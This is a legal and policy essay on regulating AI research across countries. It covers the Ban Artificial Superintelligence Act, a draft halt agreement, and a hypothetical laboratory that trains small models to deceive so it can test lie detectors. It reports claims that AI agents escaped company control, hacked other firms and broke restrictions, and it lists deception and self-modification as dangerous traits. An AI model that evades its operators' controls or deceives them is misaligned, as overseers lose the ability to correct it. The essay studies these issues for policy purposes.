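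A court doesn't need to apply the *O'Brien* test if the conduct expresses nothing. In *Arcara v. Cloud Books* (1986), the Court let New York close a bookshop because customers were using it for prostitution, and saw no First Amendment issue even though the shop sold books. Training a model is usually more like running a factory than burning a flag, because although the developer may write expressive code, the computation that trains the model doesn't communicate a message to anyone.

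A limit on very large training runs should therefore survive a First Amendment challenge, because the government fears what the finished system could do. A ban on small experiments is harder to classify. The deception laboratory's test models are too weak to threaten many people, so officials who forbade them might be worried about what others would learn from the results. That interest looks more like Texas's interest in protecting the flag. The government would reply that it was preventing a discovery, not a communication, but that argument works only if the First Amendment doesn't protect research in its own right.

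### Whether there is a right to do research

The Supreme Court has never decided whether the First Amendment protects research itself. The best argument that it does is that freedom to publish findings is worth little if the government can stop scientists from finding anything. The Court gave this argument some support in *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), a case about the sale of pharmacy records, by treating both the creation and the distribution of information as speech.

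The argument goes too far if it protects everything people do in order to learn. A chemist may not test nerve gas on strangers just because she plans to publish the results, and universities have long accepted rules on experiments with people and animals. In *Zemel v. Rusk* (1965), the Supreme Court let the government refuse an American's request to visit Cuba to see conditions there for himself, holding that the right to speak does not include an unlimited right to gather information.

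Lower courts have mostly avoided the question, even when they struck down research bans. Louisiana made it a crime to experiment on fetal tissue from abortions. The Fifth Circuit struck the law down in *Margaret S. v. Edwards* (1986) because doctors could not tell where an ordinary medical test ended and an experiment began. The Ninth Circuit struck down a similar Arizona law in *Forbes v. Napolitano* (2000). A law against "advancing AI capabilities" might fail for the same reason, since researchers who measure what a model can do often find ways to make it more capable.

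Mark and Scher doubt that a secrecy rule for AI research would survive in court, but they are more confident about what they call approval regulation, in which a developer needs permission before training or releasing a model. They compare it to the licensing of nuclear reactors, where a company must get one permit to build and another to operate. They think such a scheme would survive even if model development counts as protected speech, because its procedures would give developers enough safeguards. That seems right for a few companies training enormous models, but it is less convincing for a university group that runs twenty small experiments a week and would have to apply for each one.

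### A draft agreement to halt superintelligence

One of the most detailed proposals for restricting AI research comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that superintelligence, AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, could wipe out humanity. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition to stop progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades.

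The agreement would limit AI training runs by the number of computing operations they use. Runs above 10^24 operations would be illegal, and those between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval and monitoring. Smaller runs would need neither. Anyone with more computing power than that of sixteen H100s, a common type of AI chip, would have to keep it in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

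Article VIII of the draft would also restrict research that advances towards superintelligence, mainly work on better algorithms for general-purpose models, and research that would make the agreement harder to verify. A method for training powerful models on home computers would presumably count as both. The restrictions could later extend to approaches other than deep learning, the method behind today's models. The coalition would check compliance through intelligence gathering, whistleblowers and interviews with researchers. Scher and colleagues consider this feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. Inspectors would also check that monitored training runs used only approved methods, since a new method would be evidence of forbidden research.

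They concede that restricting research is "normally a bad idea", but would do it anyway because AI improves through better algorithms as well as more computing power. They cite an estimate that reaching a given level of ability takes a third as many operations each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^24 operations today would take 10^22 in a little over four years, and developers could then train it without telling anyone.

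The rule on chips would weaken in the same way. An H100 performs roughly 10^15 operations a second. Running at half speed, sixteen of them would need about four years to reach 10^24 operations, long enough for inspectors to find out. After four years of threefold improvement each year, the same chips could produce an equally capable model in under three weeks. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind modern language models, cut the operations needed by a factor of about seven on its own, according to the same estimate.

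This argument is sound if the aim is to stop superintelligence for decades. A government that wanted only a few years' delay could limit computing power and lower the threshold as algorithms improved, without banning research on them. The harder problem is that the plan assumes people do the research. Interviewing scientists would reveal little about research that their models were doing. Scher and colleagues warned in 2025 that once AI could do much of the work of AI development, governments would have to control how people use models as well as how they train them. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), the evaluator METR estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as in an earlier period, and attributed most of the acceleration to the company's use of AI in its own research.

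Scher and colleagues don't expect governments to accept all this at once, so they describe a staged version. The early stages cover research publication and funding, and prohibition comes later. Their general reason is that arms control has usually grown this way, starting with less demanding measures while political support builds. Governments can also act on funding without new powers, since they already decide which research to pay for.

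Scientists have voluntarily withheld publications before. Mark and Scher describe how physicists led by Leo Szilard held back nuclear papers around 1940, including one with a measurement showing that graphite would work well in a reactor. German scientists got the measurement wrong and turned to heavy water, but could never obtain enough of it.

It would be strange for the United States to start with compulsory limits on publication, because they are the measure most likely to lose in court, even though adopting them early would suit diplomats. Refusing to fund a topic is legally easy, and a cap on enormous training runs should be fairly easy to defend, but a ban on publishing AI research would be a prior restraint. An international agreement wouldn't help, because the Supreme Court held in *Reid v. Covert* (1957) that a treaty cannot free the government from the Constitution.

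### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. It has not become law. The bill would permanently ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence writes safety rules. Companies would then have to submit plans before developing advanced AI systems and get approval before releasing them, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

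Sanders and Casar narrowed their definition of superintelligence before they introduced the bill. Their early summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, included systems that "match or exceed" human abilities across a broad range of tasks. By 23 September the definition covered AI that exceeds human abilities across most domains, or that could destroy or disempower humanity, according to the sponsors' statement in *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, published by Orlando Advocate. The bill would punish people with up to 20 years in prison and companies with what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty".

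The bill restricts research mainly through its list of precursors to superintelligence. According to Reason, it treats any trait that "could lead to" superintelligence as a precursor and names six, including the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research, hack into computers, help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceive humans, and modify its own functions. Nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system that displayed even one of them, including inside a company.

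A ban that includes the word "fund" could make it a crime for a foundation to pay for work that the NSF had turned down. American law has tolerated government refusals to fund research because others remained free to pay for it.

The sponsors argue that companies are already losing control of their AI systems. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, the announcement from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office, cites cases in which systems from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta escaped control and hacked into other companies. In one incident, more than 1,000 OpenAI agents got onto the internet on their own and worked together to break the company's restrictions, and OpenAI took nearly two weeks to notice. The announcement also quotes the companies' promises to stop development if they could not keep it safe. Casar told reporters that other industries don't set their own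 safety limits based on how much risk they feel like taking. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) reports that several employees of AI companies, including a safety researcher at OpenAI, endorsed the bill.

Reason's main criticism is that the bill would ban AI that people already use. The sponsors said in their press release that current models can hack into computers and "can automate research to build smarter AI", both of which are among the listed traits. Reason also objects that the criminal penalties apply to reckless violations as well as intentional ones, and that the bill never defines recursive self-improvement (AI building better AI), which Casar has described as a main target.

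Casar has said that the bill would not pause all AI systems, but that doesn't answer the point about the most capable ones. He could reply that the bill is meant to stop those systems. That would be coherent, but it is a much bigger step than banning a machine that nobody has built. Reason's other complaint, that the bill punishes what systems might do before they have done any harm, is weaker, because the law already forbids people to keep smallpox even if it has not caused an outbreak.

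Some people who share the sponsors' worries think the bill goes too far. Gary Marcus, an AI expert who has testified to the Senate, called a permanent, unilateral ban on all research into superhuman AI "too broad", according to the conservative site RedState's *Sanders’ Gift to Beijing* (2026). He expected it to leave the United States behind. Scher and colleagues, who strongly favor a halt, estimated in 2025 that a pause by the United States alone might gain only about six months before a Chinese company caught up. The bill would direct the government to seek international agreements, but its domestic ban would not depend on them.

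Courts would treat the traits differently. FIRE argues that the function a person gives an AI system is what matters, however independently the system works. For example, a system that drives someone to Philadelphia is providing transport even if it exchanges messages along the way, while one that lobbies a senator for its user is still engaging in political speech. On that view, Congress can regulate hacking ability much as it sets speed limits.

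Deception is different because it is a form of communication. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down a law against lying about military medals. A chatbot that plays a murderer in a detective game has some capacity to deceive people. Congress would do better to forbid systems that mislead the people responsible for controlling them.

Casar told a podcast in November that a narrower "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement would be a priority in the next Congress and might attract Republicans. Such a bill would avoid the problem with deception, but it could also stop laboratories from using AI to do safety research, unless Congress wrote an exception. Scher and colleagues would not mind that much. They consider it irresponsible to rely on AI to solve the problem of controlling AI, though many safety researchers disagree.

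### The experience with gain-of-function research

In one kind of gain-of-function research, virologists make a pathogen more dangerous in order to study it, for example to learn which mutations would let a bird virus spread between people. The deception laboratory does something similar when it trains a model to lie in order to test lie detectors.

In October 2014, after accidents at federal laboratories and years of argument over two papers on H5N1 bird flu, the White House started by pausing new federal funding for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more contagious in mammals. It asked everyone else doing such work to stop voluntarily.

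The pause covered some research that almost everybody wanted. MERS does not infect ordinary mice, so scientists were adapting the virus to mice to test drugs and vaccines, and that adaptation counted as making it more dangerous to a mammal. Agency heads could exempt work urgently needed for public health or national security, and the National Institutes of Health (NIH) soon let several projects continue. In December 2017 the government ended the pause and instead began reviewing risky proposals before funding them. The review did not cover vaccine development or the monitoring of natural outbreaks.

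President Trump's order of 5 May 2025 went further. It suspended federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" until officials wrote a new policy, due within 120 days, and ended funding for such work in China and some other countries. It covered any infectious agent whose enhancement could have serious consequences for society, not only three kinds of virus. That summer the NIH reportedly flagged dozens of projects, including some on tuberculosis. Officials missed the early September 2025 deadline for the new policy.

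The order can also make employers ineligible for federal life-science grants for up to five years if their scientists break the rules. It required officials to plan how to limit the same research when the government doesn't fund it, and to propose legislation where they lacked the power to do so. In 2023, Florida had already banned research in the state that is likely to create enhanced pandemic pathogens, regardless of who funds it.

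Federal policy on these experiments has thus moved from declining to fund them towards controlling them even when others pay. How far that can go depends on whether scientists have a right to do research, which is unsettled. Aid groups defeated the anti-prostitution pledge in 2013 because they had a right to speak outside the funded programme. If scientists have no right to experiment, a funder could presumably require a university to give up a line of research in all its laboratories, including privately funded ones, as long as the condition didn't restrict publication or discussion. The university's best remaining argument would be that Congress never authorised the condition.

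### Exemptions for safety research

The draft agreement, the superintelligence bill and the rules on viruses treat research like the deception laboratory's in very different ways.

Under the agreement by Scher and colleagues, the laboratory's main protection is that its models are small. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token, or fragment of a word. Suppose the staff further train a model of seven billion parameters on ten million tokens so that it learns to deceive. That takes about 4 × 10^17 operations, less than 1/20,000 of the level at which a developer would need approval. The total could exceed the limit if it included the operations used to make the original model. One popular open model, gpt-oss-120b, took about 5 × 10^24 operations to make, which is over the limit before any further training.

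The restrictions on research don't depend on size in the same way. The agreement explicitly exempts safe, specialised uses such as self-driving cars, but not a model that lies on purpose. Studying such a model with existing methods would probably be acceptable, since the agreement targets better general-purpose models and the laboratory isn't building one. Inventing a training method that cures deception would be riskier, because such methods often make models more useful as well. Researchers developed training on human feedback partly as a safety technique, and it later helped turn language models into commercial chatbots. Scher and colleagues would not lift the halt until researchers had a record of solving safety problems over many years, so they need this work to continue. The people classifying research would therefore have to allow some methods that also improve models.

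The American bill is much harsher on the laboratory. Even a small model trained to deceive displays a listed trait, and the staff would be developing and possessing such a model. Neither the sponsors' summary nor their press releases mention an exemption for safety research. They do describe a department that would monitor systems for dangerous capabilities and supervise their removal, which would require someone to study those systems. The work might therefore continue under official supervision in companies and government laboratories while universities had to stop. The laboratory could argue that a toy model's lies could never lead to superintelligence, but that argument fails if each listed trait counts automatically.

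A British bill is aimed more narrowly at systems that could seriously damage national security by neutralising or evading human authorities, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. The laboratory's models would fall far short of that definition. But ControlAI, the campaign group behind the bill, also wants to monitor and restrict "precursors", according to its *UK ASI Draft Bill*, and these could include a small deceptive model if the list resembled the American one. Pinsent Masons notes that bills of this type rarely become law.

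Weapons law has better models for an exemption. The US biological weapons statute makes it a crime to possess an agent of a type or in a quantity not reasonably justified by a protective, research or other peaceful purpose. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets countries make small amounts of the most dangerous chemicals for research and to develop protection against them, but caps the total and requires countries to declare the facilities. Purpose alone would be a poor test for AI, because any company could describe its next model as safety research. Adding a size limit would make the claim easier to check. A law could let anyone train a small model to misbehave, require larger experiments to run on isolated computers, and require approval only for the largest.

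The laboratory would still have to decide whether to release its model's weights. Other groups need them to check its results, but a released model is no longer contained. An exemption might reasonably allow the release of models too weak to do harm and limit stronger ones to registered laboratories.

Case-by-case exemptions, like those during the 2014 pause, are more flexible, but they give officials another way to favor some researchers over others. An agency could approve experiments by groups that usually report reassuring results and delay everyone else's. That would be viewpoint discrimination, and a laboratory would find it hard to prove without the agency's records. A statutory size limit would protect laboratories better because officials couldn't adjust it according to what they expect an experiment to show.

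## The same distinction outside the United States

The US Supreme Court has never decided whether the First Amendment protects research itself or only what scientists publish about it. Constitutional texts elsewhere often explicitly promise freedom of scientific research, as the European Union's charter, the German Basic Law and the Chinese constitution do. How much protection that promise gives depends mostly on who can enforce it and how easily a government can make exceptions.

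### The European Union

Under Article 13 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, scientific research "shall be free of constraint". The official explanation, in the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights' *Article 13*, derives this right mainly from freedom of thought and expression. It also permits the limits that the European Convention on Human Rights permits on speech, including those for national security and public safety. A government may restrict research if the restriction is provided for by law, is proportionate to a genuine public aim, and leaves the essence of the freedom intact. American judges applying strict scrutiny ask similar questions but presume that the restriction is unconstitutional, while European judges weigh the two sides more evenly.

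The leading ruling on Article 13 concerns universities. In April 2017 Hungary rushed through a law under which a university from outside the European Economic Area could offer degree programs only if its home government had signed a treaty with Hungary. Every foreign university also had to teach in its home country. The law affected the Central European University in Budapest most, because it had an American charter but no American campus.

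The European Commission sued Hungary in the Court of Justice of the European Union over its restrictions on foreign universities, and won. *Judgment in Case C-66/18 Commission v Hungary* (2020) held that academic freedom protects the autonomy of universities as well as each scholar's freedom to do research and share the results. Hungary said it was keeping public order and preventing deceptive practices, but it could not point to a specific, serious threat. Central European University, which the restrictions affected, had moved most of its teaching to Vienna the year before the ruling.

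The judges found that Hungary had limited academic freedom by endangering the organisation that research depends on, even though nobody had censored a paper. A laboratory could use this part of the reasoning to argue that a government also limits academic freedom when it cuts off a university's public money for political reasons. But Hungary had obstructed universities that wanted to operate there, which is easier to condemn than refusing a subsidy.

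The charter also binds member states only when they are implementing EU law. The EU Agency for Fundamental Rights' *CJEU Case C-66/18 / Judgment* explains that Hungary lost on this point because it had broken trade commitments that form part of EU law. If a national ministry cancels grants it funded with national money, EU law may not apply. Eurac Research reports the view that Article 13 matters little in practice because the EU has only modest powers over science.

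On 2 December 2026 the Commission proposed a European Research Area Act that would fill much of this gap. Public-sector researchers could rely on it in national courts, according to ABC Color's *Bruselas propone blindar la libertad científica* (2026). Under the main terms described in Maassen and Palmowski's *The EU’s ERA Act will protect research freedom* (2026), researchers could choose their own questions and methods and reach conclusions the authorities dislike. Officials could not require political or ideological approval of research questions, or punish researchers for lawful public statements about their work.

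The proposal does not create a right to a grant. Calea Europeană's *Comisia Europeană propune un Act privind Spațiul European de Cercetare* reports that member states would keep their funding choices and national priorities. A ministry could therefore presumably move its whole AI budget from safety to manufacturing. But a minister who removed loss-of-control projects from a list reviewers had approved would come much closer to the kind of political approval the act would forbid.

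The European wording is weakest on publication. Researchers would be free to decide when and how to publish, subject to "lawfully agreed" arrangements with their funders. Stanford refused a clause that let officials block its findings on an artificial heart, and an American judge struck the clause down. A court applying the European wording would have to decide whether such a clause was lawful, and the phrase "lawfully agreed" alone provides no test for that.

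The European Parliament and the member states still have to approve the proposal. Parliament's *Resolution on the upcoming European Research Area (ERA) Act* had asked for a separate law on freedom of research with its own legal basis. The Commission instead put that freedom in the same proposal as rules on moving researchers and knowledge between countries, which may leave the freedom more exposed to bargaining.

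The EU's AI Act mostly exempts research. It does not apply to models developed and put into service solely for scientific research, or to research and testing before a product reaches the market, unless the testing takes place in real-world conditions. If the deception laboratory were in Delft, it could train a small model to lie and study it on its own computers without the act applying. A commercial release ends the exemption, so a company that later built the model into a product would have to comply. This partly addresses the worry that any developer could call its next model safety research.

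### Germany

Article 5(3) of the German Basic Law provides that "arts and sciences, research and teaching shall be free". Article 5(2) lets ordinary laws limit speech, but the Federal Constitutional Court does not apply those limits to science. The state may restrict research only to protect another constitutional value, such as human life. German law therefore protects a scientist's experiments more strongly than her political opinions. In the United States, scientists' freedom to publish is protected, but it is unclear whether their freedom to experiment is.

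The protection isn't absolute. A Hessian law required academics to consider the social consequences of their findings and to inform the university of any results they learned of that could seriously endanger life or health if used irresponsibly. The constitutional court upheld the law in 1978 but interpreted it narrowly. A duty to tell one's own university about a dangerous result is a mild restriction and would suit AI safety research rather well.

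German law also goes further than American law on funding. In a 1973 case about how universities in Lower Saxony were governed, the constitutional court held that the state must provide the staff, funds and organisation that free scholarship needs, because in many fields nobody can do independent research without them. German courts have since accepted that professors can claim the basic resources they need to do research at all, and a fair share when the university divides its budget. In 2004 the constitutional court let universities distribute money by performance, provided that the criteria suit scholarship.

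None of this entitles her to a particular project grant. If a ministry ended its AI safety programme, a professor in Munich who studies deceptive models would keep her post and basic budget but would probably lose her doctoral students and computing time. The basic budget may be enough for a historian to finish a book, but it won't pay for many training runs. According to the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights, the Greek constitution obliges the state to promote research, but it is hard for an individual researcher to claim funding under such a general duty.

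German officials have also considered using grants as punishment. In 2024, after academics signed an open letter defending pro-Palestinian protesters in Berlin, leaders of the research ministry asked staff to examine whether the signatories' funding could be affected. The press obtained emails about the request, and the minister dismissed her state secretary. Although the academics had a strong legal case, they never had to bring it because the ministry did not cut anyone's grant.

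### A Dutch export licence for a virus paper

Ron Fouchier, a virologist at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam, altered H5N1 bird flu until it spread through the air between ferrets, whose airways resemble those of humans. He announced the result in Malta in 2011. American officials, whose government had helped pay for the work, asked him and the journal *Science* to leave out details. The Dutch government required him to get a licence before publishing.

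The American debate had surprised Dutch officials, who saw export control as their only instrument, according to slides that UNODA (2021), the UN's disarmament office, published. EU rules on goods and knowledge with both civilian and military uses cover technology for making certain pathogens. The Dutch government considered sending the manuscript to a journal in Washington an export of that technology. Fouchier at first refused to apply for an export licence. He could have faced six years in prison and a fine of $102,000, according to The Trench, a site on chemical and biological weapons. He then applied under protest, the government granted the licence in April 2012, and *Science* published the paper.

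Erasmus then sued on principle. On 20 September 2013 the court in Haarlem ruled for the government, holding that publishing without a permit would have broken European rules against the spread of biological weapons, according to DutchNews' *‘Publishing research about disease-carrying virus needs export permit’* (2013). CIDRAP's *Dutch court affirms limit on publishing H5N1 findings* reported that similar H5N1 studies would also need permits.

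The EU rules exempt information in the public domain and "basic scientific research", and the court held that neither exemption applied. Under the EU definition, research counts as basic only if it is not mainly directed at a practical aim. The American exclusion also covers applied research, as long as the researchers intend to publish it. Much AI safety research has a practical aim, such as building a better lie detector, so it fits the European exemption badly. Even so, the laboratory in Delft would need a licence only if its subject were on a control list, as H5N1 was.

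In the summer of 2015 the Amsterdam appeal court annulled the ruling. (The Trench dates the decision to 15 July and the UNODA slides to 22 June.) The judges thought the lower court should not have heard the case, because Erasmus had applied for a licence and received it. The annulment removed the precedent but did not decide whether the government had been right. The next scientist in Fouchier's position can apply for a licence, and will have nothing to sue over if it is granted, or can publish without one and risk prosecution.

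The case is odd because Article 7 of the Dutch constitution lets people publish thoughts or opinions in print without prior permission. But Dutch courts cannot review whether acts of parliament comply with the constitution, and the EU's Court of Justice gives EU law precedence over national constitutions.

### The United Kingdom

British courts can't strike down an act of Parliament, although they can declare that it violates the European Convention on Human Rights. Researchers there rely more on the Haldane principle, under which ministers set the overall research budget and can favour broad priorities, while research councils choose projects through peer review. Parliament wrote the principle into the Higher Education and Research Act 2017, and ministers have to take it into account when they fund and direct UK Research and Innovation, the body that contains the councils. The principle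 gives an applicant no personal right to neutral treatment, but an official who dislikes her views normally never sees her proposal.

The principle gives little guidance on what grantees may do with their findings, which became a problem in February 2016, when the Cabinet Office announced a standard clause barring the use of government grants to influence Parliament, ministers or political parties. Ministers were mainly thinking of charities that lobbied with public money. Scientists objected that the clause would stop them from telling the government what their research meant for policy. That spring the science minister said that research council grants would be exempt, and the government then shelved the clause. New grant standards in December ruled out paid lobbying instead.

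An American court might well have upheld much of that clause, because it restricted only how recipients used the grant and left them free to lobby with other money. British researchers got it removed after objecting for two months.

In February 2025 the British government changed what its AI institute studies. Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, four months before the United States renamed its counterpart. According to GovInsider's *UK pivots from preventive to defensive stance with rebranded AI institute*, the government said the institute "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech" but on the most serious risks. In a letter to a parliamentary committee, Kyle (2025) listed chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse.

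Officials disagreed about how much had changed. Kyle's department, DSIT (2025), called the move a "reset". The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* reported that Kyle himself insisted the institute's work "won't change", and Fortune (2025) quoted the institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, as saying that its focus had been on security from the start. That is hard to reconcile with the 2023 launch announcement, in which the government promised to examine social harms such as bias and misinformation along with loss of control. Loss of control remained a concern, and the ministerial statement in Parallel Parliament (2025) warned that danger might come from the models themselves as well as from people who misuse them.

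Legally, this was a government choosing what its own staff would work on, and it would have been just as lawful in the United States. Academics who study bias could still apply to the research councils for funding, but they lost the institute's privileged access to unreleased models, which no research council can replace.

### China

Article 47 of China's constitution gives citizens the freedom to engage in scientific research. Article 51 forbids them to use their freedoms in ways that harm the interests of the state. Chinese courts do not strike down laws for violating either article, so in practice researchers may do what ordinary laws and officials allow.

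Some of those laws are public and fairly precise. Since 2021, anyone who finds a security flaw in a network product generally may not publish it before the maker has a fix, and may not give unpublished details to anyone abroad except the maker. In effect, this restricts the publication of AI security research, and it is much stricter than the voluntary delays common elsewhere. The law on state secrets covers science and technology, and people who handle secrets need approval to leave the country. The 2023 rules on generative AI, which require content to reflect "core socialist values", exempt laboratories that do not offer their models to the public.

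On 16 October 2026, two ministries proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them concerning AI, to China's list of controlled exports. The proposal would ban the export of 14 and require a licence for the other 26, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026). The ministries took comments until 15 November, but companies had to start registering such exports at once, including those already under way. ChinaTalk says no earlier revision of the list had required this.

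The draft covers the weights and source code of the most powerful models. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) reports that it would apply to models trained on "important data" that also have at least two trillion parameters or rank among the world's top ten. Shivam's *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (2026) instead lists the data and the thresholds as separate grounds, either of which would be enough, and adds a threshold of 10^26 computing operations. A Chinese laboratory could export a huge model trained without important data under the first reading but not the second.

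Open-source technology and research already in the public domain would be exempt, as in the United States. It is less clear whether a company could put new weights in the public domain without permission, because releasing them under an open licence closely resembles licensing technology to foreigners, which companies must register. The commerce ministry says it wants to prevent misuse and keep AI under human control, goals that many Western safety researchers share.

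Limits on travel are harder to confirm. In early 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese officials were warning AI researchers and executives against visiting the United States, but GZERO Media (2025) noted that there was no official ban. Bloomberg Law's *China Expands Travel Curbs to Top AI Talent at Private Firms* (2026) reported in May, citing anonymous sources, that some staff at companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek needed approval to travel abroad. Fortune (2026) added that it was unclear whether the rule depended on seniority or role, and that China had stopped the co-founders of Manus, an AI company bought by Meta, from leaving.

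The reports are plausible, since China has long held the passports of some academics and officials. They don't show how many people need permission to travel, how often officials refuse it, or whether a refusal has kept anyone from a safety conference. A researcher who doesn't know whether a rule covers her will probably ask her employer first, and may decide the trip isn't worth the trouble.

### Which protections depend on the First Amendment

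Every government in this comparison may decline to fund a subject, so that power is not specific to American law. Germany limits it slightly by guaranteeing professors a minimum level of funding.

The rule against choosing grantees by viewpoint is more distinctively American, at least as something an individual can enforce in court. Britain gets part of the same result by keeping ministers out of decisions on individual proposals, which may protect more people in an ordinary year. The University of California researchers had to sue because officials could cancel their grants directly. But the British arrangement depends on ministers respecting it, and an applicant who suspects that they haven't has little basis for a court case. The European proposal would give applicants some basis for one, if it passes.

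The strong presumption against stopping publication depends on the First Amendment. Other constitutions are worded more firmly. Spain's forbids "any form of prior censorship" of scientific work, according to the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights, and the Dutch one rules out requiring prior permission. The European Court of Human Rights, however, allows bans on publication after what it calls "the most careful scrutiny". In the *Spycatcher* case in 1991, it accepted a temporary British injunction against newspapers that wanted to print a former spy's allegations. It objected only to keeping the injunction in force after his book had come out in the United States. An American court applying the Pentagon Papers test would probably have refused the injunction from the start.

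The First Amendment protects the experiment itself less than the German constitution does. If Germany made it a crime to train any model that can deceive people, the government would have to show that the ban protected life or another constitutional value, and that a narrower ban would not be enough. It might be able to show this for enormous training runs, but it would struggle to justify banning the deception laboratory's small test models. In the United States, the laboratory would first have to persuade a court that the Constitution protects experiments at all.

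These differences matter for joint work, because an American author's rights do not cover her colleagues abroad. Suppose the laboratory writes a paper with a group in Rotterdam on a subject that the EU has put on its control list. The Americans can send the draft to a journal without permission, but the Dutch authors may need a licence to send it. If they want their names on the paper, it may have to wait for that licence.

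## What funding refusals and secrecy do to research

Courts decide whether a government may refuse to fund research or keep it secret, but they rarely learn how much research is lost as a result. Economists and sociologists have measured the loss in a few cases, usually by comparing restricted research with similar unrestricted research.

### Gun research after 1996

In 1996 Congress barred the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the main federal public health agency, from using its injury-prevention money "to advocate or promote gun control". Representative Jay Dickey of Arkansas had put the rule into a spending bill with the support of the National Rifle Association. Ladapo, Rodwin and colleagues write in *Scientific Publications on Firearms in Youth Before and After Congressional Action* that evidence linking gun ownership to health harms provoked the rule.

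The Dickey Amendment restricted advocacy and did not mention research, so the CDC could still lawfully fund studies of, say, whether a gun in the home makes suicide more likely. But Congress also cut the CDC's budget by exactly the amount the agency had been spending on firearm injuries, as *Frozen Funding on Firearm Research* recounts, and federally funded work on the subject nearly stopped. By 2011 Congress had extended similar wording to the NIH.

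Fear of the amendment seems to have limited research more than its wording did. Mark Rosenberg, who ran the CDC's injury centre at the time, took it as a warning that "if you do this kind of research, we can really harass you", according to The Politic's *The Right to Research*. Andrew Morral, who directs a gun research programme at RAND, told the magazine that administrators thought any study might look like advocacy and put their budget at risk.

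It is hard to say how many studies the amendment prevented. HuffPost reported that publications on gun violence fell by 64 percent between 1998 and 2012. Everytown for Gun Safety, which campaigns for gun control, supported the study behind that figure, according to its *New Study Finds 64 Percent Decrease in Gun Violence Research* (2016). But the number of papers published each year rose until 1999 and then stayed roughly level until 2012. Both can be right if the 64 percent measures gun papers as a share of all scientific papers, which multiplied over those years. *Temporal trend of research related to gun violence from 1981 to 2018* found a decline in each of the clinical, life and social sciences that began around 2000 and lasted about a decade.

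Morral also cited an estimate that the field produced less than 5 percent of the papers one would expect for a cause of so many deaths. Because the estimate compares guns with other causes of death, it is evidence of neglect but not of how much of that neglect began in 1996.

The National Institute of Justice, part of the Justice Department, kept paying for research on guns and crime, according to *Public health and criminal justice funding for firearm injury prevention research*. That work tends to focus on deterrence and criminal investigation, while public health researchers look more at prevention through changes in social conditions. The amendment therefore changed which questions people studied as well as how many.

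A study in *JAMA Surgery* reviewed gun papers published between 1985 and 2022. About 47 percent reported no funding, and 38 percent had support from sources such as private foundations, Medical Xpress (2024) reported. The NIH helped fund 16 percent and the CDC 11 percent. Researchers could work on guns without federal money, but presumably they mostly did studies cheap enough to do without a grant.

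In January 2013, President Obama directed the agencies to sponsor research on gun violence, but the NIH funded only three studies explicitly about firearm injury in the period that followed. Research recovered after Congress appropriated $25 million for it in 2019. The CDC and NIH awarded more than $150 million between 2020 and 2022, and the number of papers rose by 86 percent compared with the previous three years. Gun deaths also rose sharply in 2020, which probably drew in some researchers regardless of the money.

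Researchers can't fully make up for the lost years, because nobody collected the data. *Information Needs and Data Harmonization* describes the remaining records as "disordered and highly segmented". Dickey himself later told HuffPost he wished the research had continued.

### Stem cells after 2001

In August 2001 President George W. Bush allowed federal funding for research on human embryonic stem cells, but only on cell lines that already existed. Scientists obtained these cells, which can develop into any type of cell in the body, by destroying embryos. Anyone could still create new lines with private or state money. Many scientists wanted new lines because mouse cells had contaminated most of the existing ones.

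Furman, Murray and Stern (2012), in *Growing Stem Cells*, estimated the effect from citations. They took 16 founding papers on human embryonic stem cells and counted every later paper that cited one as follow-on work. For comparison, they used 51 founding papers on RNA interference, a method of switching genes off. Americans had pioneered both fields in 1998, but the government had restricted only stem cell research. They measured how far American follow-on work fell behind foreign work in stem cells, then subtracted the corresponding change in RNA interference to account for the general decline in the American share of science.

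In 2002 and 2003, American follow-on research on stem cells was about 59 percent below what this comparison predicted. From 2004 to 2007 the gap averaged 29 percent, and by 2007 the researchers could no longer detect one.

The recovery was uneven. The 25 leading American universities recovered almost completely, though over the whole period their output fell by about 33 percent, compared with 46 percent at other American institutions. Harvard's stem cell institute had raised about $50 million from donors by 2006. American scientists who worked with foreign partners were largely unaffected after 2001. State governments also helped, but their first research grants came only in December 2005, after the recovery had started.

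Other scientists cut back on their research. Fred Gage of the Salk Institute said in The Scientist's *Bush and Science at Loggerheads* that he was limiting his effort in the field because using private money meant raising funds and setting up a separate laboratory with its own staff and equipment.

The timing is a weak point in the study. Bush announced the policy in August 2001 and papers take six months to a year to appear, yet American work had already fallen by about half that year. Furman and colleagues blame uncertainty after the 2000 election, when the new administration froze pending grant proposals. That is plausible, but scientists must have started many of the papers published in 2001 before anyone knew who had won.

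Vakili, McGahan and colleagues (2015), in *Progress in Human Embryonic Stem Cell Research in the United States*, reached a different conclusion. They counted 1,847 papers on these cells up to 2010 and found no significant effect on total American output. Their shares of world publications since the late 1990s also allow a comparison with countries that restricted the research itself:

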